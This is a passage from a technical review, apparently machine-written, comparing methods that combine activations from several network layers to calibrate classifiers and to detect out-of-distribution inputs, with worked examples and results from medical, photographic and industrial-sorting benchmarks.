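Unlike methods that use only the final output, LATES can treat two images with the same final output differently, and so reduce the loss that remains even after perfect calibration. Its 0.117 reduction in log-loss on ImageNet may partly reflect this, but it may also include corrections to the 1,000 probabilities that structured matrix scaling could have made from the final layer alone. Tests on CalArena can't separate the two effects, because it supplies probabilities and labels but not the activations that LATES needs.

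As of the end of 2026, no one seems to have replicated LATES or tested it on vision transformers. Results for other calibrators on transformers are mixed. *Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration* (2024) found that methods applied after training hardly improved a vision transformer's calibration, and that its own method, which limits extreme values in the features before the final layer, helped a little. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024) used a different scaling for each image and reports better calibration for three transformers at every level of corruption.

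DAC's result for ViT-B comes closest to testing layer fusion on a transformer. The network was already well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.038 over clean and corrupted images. The best method using only the final layer reduced this to 0.037, and adding DAC to that method reduced it to 0.033.

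## How are several layers combined to detect unfamiliar inputs?

Density-aware calibration lowers the network's confidence in its prediction for an image when the image's activations lie far from those of the training images. Such distances can also flag out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs directly. Most detectors that use several layers compute a score at each layer and merge the scores into one. They differ in what they measure, how they merge the scores, and what data they need.

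### Distance to the nearest class

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors compares a new image with stored training images at every layer. The Mahalanobis detector, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, keeps only a summary of those images. At layer k it stores the mean activation μ of every class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how activations vary around their class means:

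$$\mu_{k,c} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_k(x_i), \qquad \Sigma_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h_k(x_i)-\mu_{k,c})(h_k(x_i)-\mu_{k,c})^\top$$

N_c is the number of training images in class c, and N is the total. To keep the vectors short, Lee and colleagues average each channel over the grid first. The score at layer k is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, and the detector adds the scores of all layers with weights α:

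$$M_k(x) = \max_c\, -(h_k(x)-\mu_{k,c})^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (h_k(x)-\mu_{k,c}), \qquad \text{score}(x) = \sum_k \alpha_k M_k(x)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to differences in directions where training images vary little. An image counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) if its total score falls below a threshold.

If the activations of each class had a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, with the same covariance for every class, the class probabilities would have exactly the form of a softmax layer. Lee and colleagues take this as a reason to expect Gaussian activations, although other distributions also lead to a softmax. Their argument applies only to the activations just before the logits. At that layer, assigning each test image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the softmax, which gives the Gaussian assumption some support. At earlier layers, the distance to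 a class mean is just a convenient measure.

Sharing one covariance matrix between classes also lets the estimate use training images from every class. Estimating an invertible covariance matrix for 512 channels requires more than 512 images, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class.

For example, a classifier of cats and dogs might have only two numbers per activation, which vary independently. The table shows a new image at two layers.

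| Layer | Cat mean | Dog mean | Variances | New image | Squared distance to cat | Squared distance to dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0, 0) | (6, 0) | 4 and 0.25 | (2, 2) | 17 | 20 |
| Last | (0, 0) | (8, 0) | 1 and 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 50 |

At the last layer, the image looks like an ordinary cat. If activations are Gaussian, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of real cats from their mean is 2, and 37% of them lie further out than this image. At the early layer, the image's squared distance is 17, and only about one cat in 5,000 would be that far out. Its Euclidean distance from the cat mean there is 2.8, which is less than that of a cat at (−4, 0), whose squared Mahalanobis distance is only 4. The image is unusual because it differs from the mean in the second direction, where cats hardly vary.

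Whether the detector flags the image depends on the layers' weights. If each layer has a weight of 0.5, the total is −9.5. Assuming the two layers vary independently, a threshold that accepts 95% of cats is about −4.7, so the detector flags the image. If the last layer has a weight of 0.9 and the early one 0.1, the total is −3.5 and the threshold is about −5.6, so the detector accepts the image.

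Lee and colleagues optionally shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, then measure the distance again. In their experiments, this separated ordinary images from out-of-distribution ones more clearly. This step requires a backward pass and a second forward pass for each layer, and the size of the shift is another setting to tune.

### Why tuning on OOD samples makes the test too easy

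Lee and colleagues fitted the weights by logistic regression on 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 OOD images from the same dataset as the OOD test images. A detector tested on house numbers had therefore already learned which layers separate house numbers from the training data. In deployment, though, nobody knows in advance what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

In the cat example, if the weights are fitted on OOD images that differ mainly at the early layer, that layer might get a weight of 0.9 and the last layer 0.1. An image with a squared distance of 2 at the early layer and 17 at the last would then score −3.5 and pass as familiar, although its distance at the last layer alone would have been enough to flag it.

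Lee and colleagues also tuned the detector using adversarial images instead of real OOD images. Adversarial images are ordinary images with small pixel changes designed to cause mistakes. The table shows the share of OOD images that the detector caught while accepting 95% of ordinary ones.

| Network and training data | OOD images | Tuned on the same kind of OOD images | Tuned on adversarial images |
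|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 90.8% | 89.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 90.9% | 56.6% |

Within each row, the network and the class statistics are the same, and only the layer weights and the size of the pixel shift differ. For the ResNet, much of the apparent ability to detect house numbers came from using images of house numbers to choose those two settings.

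Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, add that detectors fitted this way don't transfer to other OOD datasets or other networks. Each combination of training data, network and OOD data would need its own detector.

### Correlations between features

Sastry and Oore's method needs no out-of-distribution (OOD) images. It checks whether the network's activations for an image resemble those for training images that it gave the same label. If the network labels an image "tiger", but its channels are active together in ways that never occurred among the training images it labelled "tiger", the method treats this mismatch as a sign that the image is OOD.

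Write a layer's output as a matrix F with one row per channel and one column per position in the grid. The Gram matrix is

$$G = F F^\top$$

Each entry belongs to a pair of channels. It multiplies their values at every position and adds up the products, so it is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. Gram matrices are a common way to describe textures. Sastry and Oore extend them with powers p from 1 to 10, taking powers and roots of each entry separately:

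$$G^{(p)} = \bigl(F^p\, (F^p)^\top\bigr)^{1/p}$$

Higher powers emphasize the strongest activations. If the products of two channels' activations at three positions are 2, 2 and 2 in one image and 6, 0 and 0 in another, the entry for p = 1 is 6 for both images. For p = 10, the entry is 2.2 for the first image and 6 for the second.

The detector then works as follows.

1. Run the training images through the network and group them by predicted class.
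2. For each class, layer and power, record the lowest and highest value of every entry.
3. For a new image, measure how far each entry v lies outside the range for the predicted class:

$$\delta(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min \le v \le \max \\ (\min - v)/|\min| & \text{if } v < \min \\ (v - \max)/|\max| & \text{if } v > \max \end{cases}$$

4. Add up the deviations at each layer, divide by that layer's average deviation on held-out ordinary images, and sum over the layers.

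If an entry ranged from 10 to 20 for training images that the network classified as "tiger", a value of 15 adds nothing, 26 adds 0.3 and 5 adds 0.5. The division in the last step keeps layers with many channels from dominating and replaces fitted weights. The method doesn't need true labels because the ranges depend on the network's predictions.

In a large network, a full Gram matrix has too many entries to store. The last block of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so with 1,000 classes and ten powers the detector would have to store about 42 billion minimums and maximums for that block alone. Sastry and Oore keep only the sum of each row, which cuts the number to 41 million. Using the sums changed the results by less than 0.5% in their experiments.

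A range depends on the two most extreme training images, so a single odd image can widen it. The detector also checks each entry separately, so it would miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. Sastry and Oore tried measuring the distance from the average instead, but found the ranges more robust overall.

### Class prototypes

Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, use class means without a covariance matrix and compare only the directions of activations. At each chosen layer they average every channel over the grid and scale the resulting vector to length 1. The mean of these vectors over labelled images of a class, scaled to length 1 again, is the class's prototype p. With z for the new image's scaled vector, the product of z and p is the cosine of the angle between them:

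$$m_k(x) = \max_c\; z_k(x)^\top p_{k,c}, \qquad \text{OOD score}(x) = 1 - \frac{\sum_k w_k\, m_k(x)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If an image's highest cosine similarities at three blocks are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, their equally weighted average is 0.85, so the image's OOD score is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

The method is simple, but it discards information that the Mahalanobis detector uses. Activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction and get the same score, so the detector can't identify unusually weak or strong activations. It also gives every direction the same weight, although a class may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another.

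Gul and colleagues give the last three stages of a ResNet equal weights. They also tried giving the most weight to the earliest, middle or last of the three, but equal weights worked best for detecting OOD images. They made this comparison on OOD benchmarks, so the choice of weights still involves some tuning on OOD data. But choosing one of four schemes for all datasets leaves much less room for overfitting than learning new weights for each dataset.

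### Choosing layers by entropy

In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) choose which layers to average. They work mainly with CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of texts such as "a photo of a dog", one for each class. To get a prediction from an intermediate layer, they apply CLIP's own final projection to it, much as the logit lens applies a language model's output head. With I_k(x) for the image's vector at layer k and T_j for the text vector of class j, the layer's score is the highest class probability:

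$$S_k(x) = \max_j \frac{e^{\cos(I_k(x),\,T_j)/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{\cos(I_k(x),\,T_i)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ is 1 in their main experiments. The candidates are all sets of up to five layers that include the final one, which makes 562 sets for a network with twelve layers. For each set A, the method averages the layers' scores for a sample of unlabelled in-distribution images and sorts these averages into bins. With p_b for the share of images in bin b, it picks the set with the lowest entropy:

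$$H(A) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

When entropy is low, ordinary images get similar scores, which should make an unusual score easier to spot. But the formula contains no OOD scores, so it can't measure how well the layers separate OOD images from ordinary ones. If one set of layers gives every image the same score, its entropy is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. If another set spreads ordinary images evenly over the two highest bins and puts all OOD images in lower ones, its entropy is 0.69 and its AUROC is 1. The rule would choose the first set, even though it can't distinguish OOD images from ordinary ones. Entropy also ignores the order of the bins, so scores split evenly between the lowest and highest bins have the same entropy as scores split evenly between two neighbouring ones.

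The evidence for the rule is therefore empirical. In CLIP, layer sets with lower entropy tended to produce fewer false positives on four OOD datasets, especially when the sets were small. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found the method less effective for models whose layers give flatter or more redundant predictions. The best sets also differed between ImageNet and Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday objects, so users have to repeat the selection for their own data.

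The theoretical argument for averaging includes the mistaken claim that averaging makes the expected gap between ordinary and OOD scores larger than the gap at any single layer. The gap between averages is the average of the gaps, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If ordinary images score 0.2 higher than OOD images at one layer and 0.1 higher at another, the gap after averaging is 0.15. Averaging can still improve detection when it reduces the random spread of the scores by more than it reduces the gap.

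### Merging scores for text

*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) describes a general method for text classifiers. The method computes an existing anomaly score for each of the L layers and C classes, which gives each text an L × C table of scores. The score can be the Mahalanobis distance, with a separate covariance matrix for each class. It can also measure how central a text is among the training texts of a class, by counting how many lie on either side of it along random directions. A third option is the cosine similarity to the closest training text, which doesn't use classes and so gives one number per layer.

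The method merges each class's scores across all layers, then takes the lowest merged score. The Mahalanobis detector and prototype fusion instead pick the best class at each layer and then merge the results. The order of these steps can make a large difference. Suppose a text's distances from class A are 1 at an early layer and 9 at a late one, while its distances from class B are 9 and 1. Picking the nearest class at each layer gives 1 both times, so the average is 1 and the text looks familiar. Averaging over the layers first gives 5 for each class, so the final score is 5, which reflects that the text resembles a different class at each layer.

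The simplest ways to combine the layers' scores are to take their mean, median or minimum. A more elaborate method is to train an ordinary anomaly detector on the layer scores of every training text in a class. One such detector, the isolation forest, splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate one text from the rest. Unusual texts usually take fewer splits.

An anomaly detector can flag unusual combinations of layer scores that averaging would miss. If training texts always have similar scores at two layers, such as (1, 1), (3, 3) or (5, 5), then a new text with scores of (1, 5) is unusual, even though each score is common on its own and so is their average of 3.

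The method is unsupervised in that it needs no OOD samples, but the class-based scores still require labelled training texts. The anomaly detector learns from the scores of the same texts used to compute the class statistics, and these scores may look more normal than those of new in-distribution texts. The cosine similarity between a training text and itself is always 1, so that comparison should also be excluded. Training the anomaly detector on held-out texts would avoid both problems.

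### Smoothness between layers

Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, look at the step from one layer to the next. Their method, BLOOD, measures how much the next activation would change if the current one changed slightly. The Jacobian J_k is the matrix of all the derivatives of layer k + 1 with respect to layer k, and the score is the sum of their squares:

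$$\phi_k(x) = \lVert J_k \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} \left(\frac{\partial h_{k+1,i}}{\partial h_{k,j}}\right)^2$$

A low value means a smooth transition. Jelenić and colleagues expect training to smooth the transitions for inputs like the training data but leave them rougher for other inputs, so a high value suggests an OOD input.

They tested two language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which have activations of 768 numbers. The Jacobian between two layers then has 589,824 entries, which would be slow to compute for every text. Instead, the method draws random vectors v and w whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and uses the identity

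$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(w^\top J v)^2\bigr] = \lVert J \rVert_F^2$$

For a small Jacobian with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), the sum of the squared entries is 6. If every entry of v and w is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the squared product of v, the Jacobian and w is equally likely to be 16, 4, 4 or 0, so its average is also 6.

Jelenić and colleagues average over 50 pairs of normally distributed vectors. The standard error of their estimate is 20% to 40% of the true value, depending on the Jacobian, so the method can't reliably detect small differences between two texts.

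The final score is either the average over all transitions or the value for the last transition alone. The last transition alone was more often the better choice, probably because fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) changes the upper layers most. This version compares only two neighbouring layers, so it doesn't combine information from across the network.

In most set-ups, fine-tuning changed the activations of in-distribution texts more than those of OOD texts, as expected. But when RoBERTa was fine-tuned on four harder tasks, the activations of both changed by similar amounts, or those of OOD texts changed more. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that hard tasks require larger adjustments, which also make transitions rougher for OOD texts. How well smoothness reveals OOD texts may therefore depend on the difficulty of the training task.

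### What each detector needs

Jelenić and colleagues distinguish white-box detectors, which need the network's weights, from open-box ones, which also need data or control over training. BLOOD is white-box, so it suits someone who has downloaded a model without its training data. They would still need some in-distribution inputs to set a threshold. The other methods in this section also need in-distribution data to compute their scores or choose their layers.

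| Detector | In-distribution data | OOD samples | What it stores | Main extra work per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Labelled training set | Yes, or adversarial images | Class means and a covariance matrix per layer | Distances to all classes, optional backward passes |
| Gram matrices | Training set and held-out images, no labels | No | Ranges for every class, layer and power | Ten Gram matrices per layer |
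| Prototype fusion | Labelled sample | No | One vector per class and layer | Cosines to all prototypes |
| Entropy selection | Unlabelled sample and class names | No | The chosen layers and the text vectors | Cosines to all class texts at the chosen layers |
| Text aggregation | Training set, with labels for class-based scores | No | Statistics or training activations for every layer, and an anomaly detector | Scores for all layers and classes |
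| Smoothness | None | No | Nothing | 50 Jacobian products per transition |

Gul and colleagues found that 5% to 10% of the training images were enough for good prototypes, and that using more, up to about 25%, brought smaller gains. Prototypes also take little memory. With 1,000 classes, the prototypes for the last block of ResNet-50 contain 2 million numbers, compared with about 6 million for the Mahalanobis detector and 41 million for Gram matrices with row sums. Separate covariance matrices for each class and layer can take far more memory. A text classifier with 150 classes and 12 layers of 768 numbers each would need about a billion entries.

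Merging the scores takes little time. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* reports about one millisecond per text for an isolation forest and 0.03 milliseconds for a mean. Meza De la Jara and colleagues took about 50 seconds to choose the layers, a step needed only once for each training distribution. With one version of CLIP, processing an image then took 218 milliseconds using the last layer and 225 using all layers, but the standard deviations were above 150 milliseconds, so the true difference is unclear. The slowest steps are probably the pixel shift in the Mahalanobis detector and the Jacobian products in BLOOD, because both require computing derivatives for each new input.

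## When does combining layers beat the last layer at spotting unfamiliar inputs?

Whether a detector gains from using several layers depends heavily on the images. The Mahalanobis detector gives the clearest comparison because researchers have tested one version that adds up distances from all layers and another that uses only the last activation before the logits. Zhang and colleagues ran both on photographs for OpenOOD v1.5, and Gutbrod and colleagues ran both on medical images for OpenMIBOOD. The table gives the AUROC for near-OOD images, then for far-OOD images.

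| Familiar images | Mahalanobis, all layers | Mahalanobis, last activation | Nearest neighbours, last activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.604 / 0.739 | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.906 / 0.930 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.543 / 0.693 | 0.619 / 0.747 | 0.816 / 0.932 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.497 / 0.675 | 0.554 / 0.743 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| Tumour tissue | 0.918 / 1.000 | 0.632 / 0.909 | 0.616 / 0.902 |
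| Keyhole surgery | 0.971 / 0.985 | 0.765 / 0.515 | 0.554 / 0.378 |
| Brain scans | 0.995 / 1.000 | 0.962 / 1.000 | 0.977 / 1.000 |

On photographs, the extra layers lower every score. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the all-layer version gets 0.463 on near-OOD images, which is worse than guessing. On medical images, the extra layers help wherever there is room for improvement. There is little room on the brain scans, which are used with an Alzheimer's disease classifier, because one layer already gives a nearly perfect score.

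The surgery benchmark also shows how poorly the output alone can detect unfamiliar inputs. Its classifier recognises instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. When it predicted "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames of robotic kidney surgery in pigs. Softmax confidence therefore tended to be higher on the unfamiliar frames, and its AUROC for detecting them was 0.35, while the all-layer Mahalanobis detector reached 0.999.

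### Poor weights or useless layers?

In Lee and colleagues' design, the one-layer detector is a special case of the all-layer one, with a weight of zero for every other layer. With good weights, the all-layer detector should therefore do about as well as the last activation alone. If it scores 0.604 on CIFAR-10 and the one-layer version scores 0.842, the fitted weights (or the size of the pixel shift) must have been a poor fit for the test images. The result doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing useful.

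The two benchmarks differ in how their tuning images were chosen. Zhang and colleagues used OOD images from classes that don't appear in the test, to avoid the overoptimistic results of earlier work. For CIFAR-10, they used 20 classes from Tiny ImageNet, which has a different source from CIFAR. Fitting on these images may have favoured layers that respond to an image's source, and those layers wouldn't help detect CIFAR-100 images, which come from the same collection as CIFAR-10.

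Gutbrod and colleagues fitted the weights on held-out parts of the same near-OOD datasets that they used for testing. For the tissue benchmark, these were other slides of the same tumour types. The all-layer detector could therefore learn which layers best distinguish those tumour types, while the one-layer version had no weights to fit. This advantage probably raised the near-OOD scores. But the detector also separated far-OOD cells perfectly, even though the tuning images included none, so the advantage can't explain all of its performance.

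Combining layers can also work on photographs if the combination is more cautious, as in the prototype method of Gul and colleagues, which weights its layers equally. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, its average AUROC over five OOD datasets was 0.950, versus 0.917 for NNGuide, which uses only the last activation and the logits. In a second test, with CIFAR-100 and house numbers as the OOD images, its lead shrank to 0.007. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it beat all nine rival methods by at least 0.034. With RegNet, another convolutional network, it came second, 0.035 behind ReAct, which limits unusually large values in the last activation.

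### The scanner or the tumour?

A common explanation for the disagreement is that early layers detect covariate shift and late layers detect semantic shift. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which change with the camera, while late layers respond to what the image shows. A detector that uses early layers should then do well when unfamiliar images come from a different device, but add little when only the content is new.

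The tissue benchmark allows a direct test because its slides come from several tumour types, scanners and laboratories. The classifier was trained on one tumour type from one scanner, and it sorts small crops into dividing cells, cells that only look like they are dividing, and everything else. The table averages the AUROCs that Gutbrod and colleagues report, grouped by how the test slides differ from the training slides.

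| What differs | Sets of slides | All layers | Last activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner only | 2 | 0.992 | 0.586 |
| Tumour type only | 2 | 0.726 | 0.581 |
| Tumour type, plus scanner or staining | 5 | 0.995 | 0.653 |

The all-layer detector recognises a change of scanner almost perfectly, even when the tumour type and labels stay the same. On the two sets where only the tumour type changes, its AUROC falls to 0.726, and to catch 95% of the cells in either set it would also have to flag at least 84% of the familiar cells. For four of the five sets in the bottom row, it would have to flag only 1.2% of them. Most of its success on this benchmark therefore comes from recognising the scanner or the stain, as Gutbrod and colleagues also conclude.

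But 0.726 is still well above 0.581, so the extra layers seem to help with a new tumour type too, perhaps because a different tissue also has a different colour and texture. The slides may also differ in ways nobody recorded, such as age or thickness. The familiar test crops come from only five slides, so the exact size of this gain is uncertain.

Smoke in the surgical videos fits the explanation less well. Smoke changes how a frame looks but not the instrument in it, so early layers should detect it. The all-layer detector scored 0.844 with heavy smoke but only 0.457 with moderate smoke, so it rated moderately smoky frames as slightly more familiar than clear ones. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the smoke was faint and often away from the instruments that the network had learned to focus on.

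How the videos were divided may matter more. The clear test frames come from one operation that the network had never seen. The smoky test frames come from five operations, including the four whose clear frames the network trained on. A smoky frame from a known operation may well resemble the training data more than a clear frame from a new one. On moderate smoke, nearest neighbours scored only 0.240 and softmax confidence 0.238. Faint smoke alone can't easily explain these scores, because undetectable smoke should give about 0.5.

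Natural images are a bigger problem for this explanation, because they show that the type of shift can't fully account for the results. It accounts for the poor near-OOD result on CIFAR-10, where part of the near-OOD data comes from the same collection as the familiar images. But the far-OOD digits, textures and scenery differ from CIFAR-10 in the simple features that early layers register, so the all-layer detector should have done very well on them. It scored 0.739, against 0.897 for the last activation.

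### Is a scanner alarm useful?

Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photo of a dog as a familiar image, so they would call the scanner result a fault. They note that users tend to withhold or distrust the answer for a flagged image, so a detector that flags altered images leads them to withhold or distrust correct answers. When they added corrupted pictures, drawings and other renderings, and newly collected photographs of the ImageNet classes to the familiar images, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10%. The smallest drop was from 0.729 to 0.662, for a method that first sorts images into broad groups of classes.

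Gutbrod and colleagues take the opposite view for medicine. Hospitals often have little training data, and privacy rules restrict access to more, so making a classifier robust to every scanner may be unrealistic. In that case, detecting a change of scanner is a more practical way to protect against errors.

I think the medical argument holds for a single warning but is weaker for daily use. If a laboratory replaces its scanner, the all-layer detector will flag nearly every image from the new one, which is a good reason to stop and check whether the classifier still works. After that check, the detector can't pick out the few strange cells among thousands of flagged ones until someone refits it. The laboratory would also already know about a new scanner, so the warning is most useful for changes that nobody noticed, such as a fading stain or a failing lamp.

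A simpler tool might be enough to detect a change of device. Gutbrod and colleagues cite earlier work on three-dimensional scans in which methods that used only the distribution of brightness in the image did about as well as methods that used deep layers. A detector that uses a network's layers should first have to beat that baseline at this task.

The scanner result is almost irrelevant to a pathologist who wants to know whether a slide shows an unfamiliar tumour. The relevant AUROC is 0.726, and even that came after tuning on the same tumour types.

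### How much the familiar images vary

A different explanation looks at the familiar images. An early layer can register a real difference and still be a poor detector, if familiar images differ just as much among themselves. Suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ for both familiar and unfamiliar images, and the two averages are Δ apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

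where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. What counts is the gap relative to the spread.

A last layer with a gap of 2 between its mean scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and a standard deviation of 1, has an AUROC of 0.92. Adding the score of an early layer with a gap of 0.5 raises the total gap to 2.5, whatever the early layer's standard deviation. This example assumes that the two scores vary independently.

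| Spread of the early layer's score | Early layer alone | Sum of both layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (varied photographs) | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 (uniform images) | 0.76 | 0.94 |

The early layer shows the same difference in both rows, but including it makes the sum much worse for varied photographs and better for uniform images. In the first row, the best weights would give the early layer about 3% of the last layer's weight. That would only bring the AUROC back to 0.92, so the early layer would add practically nothing.

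This fits most of the results so far. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain many kinds of backgrounds, lighting and cameras, while the tissue crops all come from one scanner and one staining procedure. Gutbrod and colleagues found that pixel brightness had an average standard deviation of about 0.15 in their tissue and surgery images, compared with 0.226 in ImageNet. They suggest that this lower variance, together with the small number of classes, makes the activations more cohesive and so easier to model. This explanation is only a hypothesis, since these datasets differ from ImageNet in many other ways.

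### A sorting machine with one camera

A better test of both explanations would keep the camera, lighting and background the same and change only the object. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, come close to this with 3.1 million images from an industrial sorting machine. Items from 444 classes, including almonds, wheat grains and pasta, slide down a chute and fall past a camera in front of a blue light. The dataset's average pixel variation, 0.154, is close to that of the medical images.

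They defined four tasks with 7 to 324 familiar classes of food. Near-OOD images show other foods, and far-OOD images show objects such as glass, stones and cigarette butts, all photographed by the same machine. A third group consists of ordinary photographs from ImageNet and similar datasets, and a fourth consists of synthetic images such as noise and stripes. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four tasks, two network architectures and three training runs.

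| Detector | What it reads | Other foods | Non-food | Ordinary photographs | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | Many layers | 0.881 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| ATS | Many layers | 0.764 | 0.860 | 0.998 | 0.956 |
| ViM | Last activation and logits | 0.855 | 0.936 | 0.971 | 0.964 |
| Nearest neighbours | Last activation | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.940 |
| Mahalanobis | Last activation | 0.823 | 0.878 | 0.922 | 0.897 |
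| Softmax confidence | Output | 0.799 | 0.859 | 0.810 | 0.777 |

ATS uses activations from intermediate layers to set a temperature for each image, and ViM adds the part of the last activation that varies little among familiar images. The comparison of 22 methods did not include the all-layer Mahalanobis detector.

The Gram detector came first in all four groups, so a method that reads many layers can win without any change of camera, which counts against the idea that such detectors only recognise the camera. Reading many layers is a large advantage when the whole scene changes, but a small or uncertain one when only the object does. On ordinary photographs, the Gram detector accepted none of the unfamiliar images while accepting 95% of the familiar ones, whereas ViM accepted 16% of the unfamiliar images. On other foods, the Gram detector accepted 36% and nearest neighbours 44%. ATS is excellent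 on photographs but worse than plain softmax confidence on other foods.

The distinction between covariate and semantic shift is also too crude for these images. A coffee bean among almonds is a semantic shift because it belongs to a new class, but it also differs in colour and texture, which an early layer can detect. It is more useful to ask whether the difference is visible in simple features. Even when it is, the Gram detector makes odd mistakes. In the almond task, it accepted 93% of rye flakes, 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts as familiar.

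Krumpl and colleagues also tested whether the background of an image revealed its class. They covered the almonds with plain blue and trained a network on the rest of the image. It did no better than guessing, which rules this out for those seven classes. However, the machine's settings suit food, so glass and other non-food items may appear overexposed or full of reflections, which would make them easier to detect.

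In OpenOOD v1.5, the same detector did worse than softmax confidence on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs were 0.587 and 0.717 on CIFAR-10, and 0.617 and 0.797 on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this contrast to the data, but part of it may come from the software, because they used a modified implementation of the Gram detector. Food images of the same class formed tighter clusters in their ResNet18 than ImageNet images did in a ResNet50, with ratios of between-class to within-class distance of 3.67 and 1.31. Because the networks also differed, these ratios don't isolate the effect of the data.

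The number of classes seems to matter less than Gutbrod and colleagues suspected, at least for the Gram detector. As the tasks grew from 7 to 324 classes, methods that adjust the last activation overtook nearest neighbours and one-layer Mahalanobis, but the Gram detector kept its advantage.

Even on one dataset with one camera, whether reading more layers helps can depend on the network. In the almond task, with a ConvNeXt-T pretrained on ImageNet, ViM beat the Gram detector on both near-OOD images (0.947 to 0.939) and far-OOD images (0.959 to 0.936). With a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, the Gram detector beat ViM on both near-OOD images (0.928 to 0.868) and far-OOD images (0.956 to 0.917).

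### Seven kinds of pretrained model

Meza De la Jara and colleagues examined this dependence on the network more systematically by comparing seven kinds of pretrained image model, including CLIP, a supervised vision transformer and several models trained without labels. ImageNet was the familiar dataset, and the OOD images showed plants and animals (iNaturalist), scenes (SUN and Places) and textures.

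The first experiments tested each layer alone by passing its output through the model's own final head. Most models spotted unfamiliar inputs best at or near the last layer. The exceptions were small and inconsistent, such as a lower false positive rate at layer 3 of DINOv2, a model trained without labels.

The method may partly explain this result, because applying the final head to an earlier layer can give misleading predictions, as sometimes happens with the logit lens. Measuring an input's distance from the training images at the same layer might work better.

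Averaging the scores of several layers helped some models and not others. CLIP improved steadily with more layers, and three to six well-chosen layers gave the best results. Two models trained without labels, MAE and MoCo v3, improved moderately. The supervised transformers hardly changed. In the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, combining many layers raised the false positive rate.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute the difference to how the layers relate to one another. In CLIP, activations change a lot from layer to layer, but the layers often agree on the most likely class, and confidence rises gradually. In supervised transformers, the early layers give almost the same probability to every class, and confidence appears suddenly near the end. If an early layer gives each of 1,000 classes a probability of about 0.001 for familiar and unfamiliar images alike, including it in the average adds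 a constant to every image's score, which can't change how the images rank.

The table shows their entropy rule's results for two versions of CLIP, which cut the image into patches 16 or 32 pixels wide. The figures are FPR95, here the percentage of OOD images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Model and layers | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
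| ViT-B/16, last layer | 30.7 | 37.4 | 43.7 | 57.3 | 42.3 |
| ViT-B/16, several layers | 16.0 | 45.6 | 35.7 | 25.5 | 30.7 |
| ViT-B/32, last layer | 33.9 | 41.0 | 46.7 | 60.9 | 45.6 |
| ViT-B/32, several layers | 12.0 | 29.0 | 35.7 | 39.4 | 29.0 |

For ViT-B/16, the average falls by 11.6 points. About two thirds of that comes from the texture images alone, as we would expect if earlier layers mainly add information about texture. On SUN, the same combination lets through 8 points more of the unfamiliar images. The paper's discussion says the largest improvements were on SUN and Places, because early layers preserve layout and background, but these figures don't support that. The content of SUN can't explain the worse result either, since ViT-B/32 improves by 12 points on the same images.

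The gain is also smaller against stronger methods. The baseline in the table uses only CLIP's summary of the whole image. The best competing method, which also uses local parts of the image, averages 33.1 with ViT-B/16, and using several layers improves on that by 2.4 points. With Pascal VOC as the familiar dataset, the competing method is slightly better, at 26.7 versus 27.0. Adding intermediate layers to two detectors that also compare images with the names of absent classes reduced their FPR95 by 1.6 and 2.0 points, but for ViT-L/14 the reduction was only 0.07.

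Near-OOD images give the clearest evidence that the roles of early and late layers are not neatly separate. On two difficult ImageNet benchmarks whose new classes look similar to the old ones, combining several layers raised the average AUROC from 0.681 to 0.757. This gain was larger than on the easier far-OOD datasets, where AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.935, but the near-OOD detector is still weak because it accepts three quarters of the unfamiliar images.

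### Do the best layers carry over?

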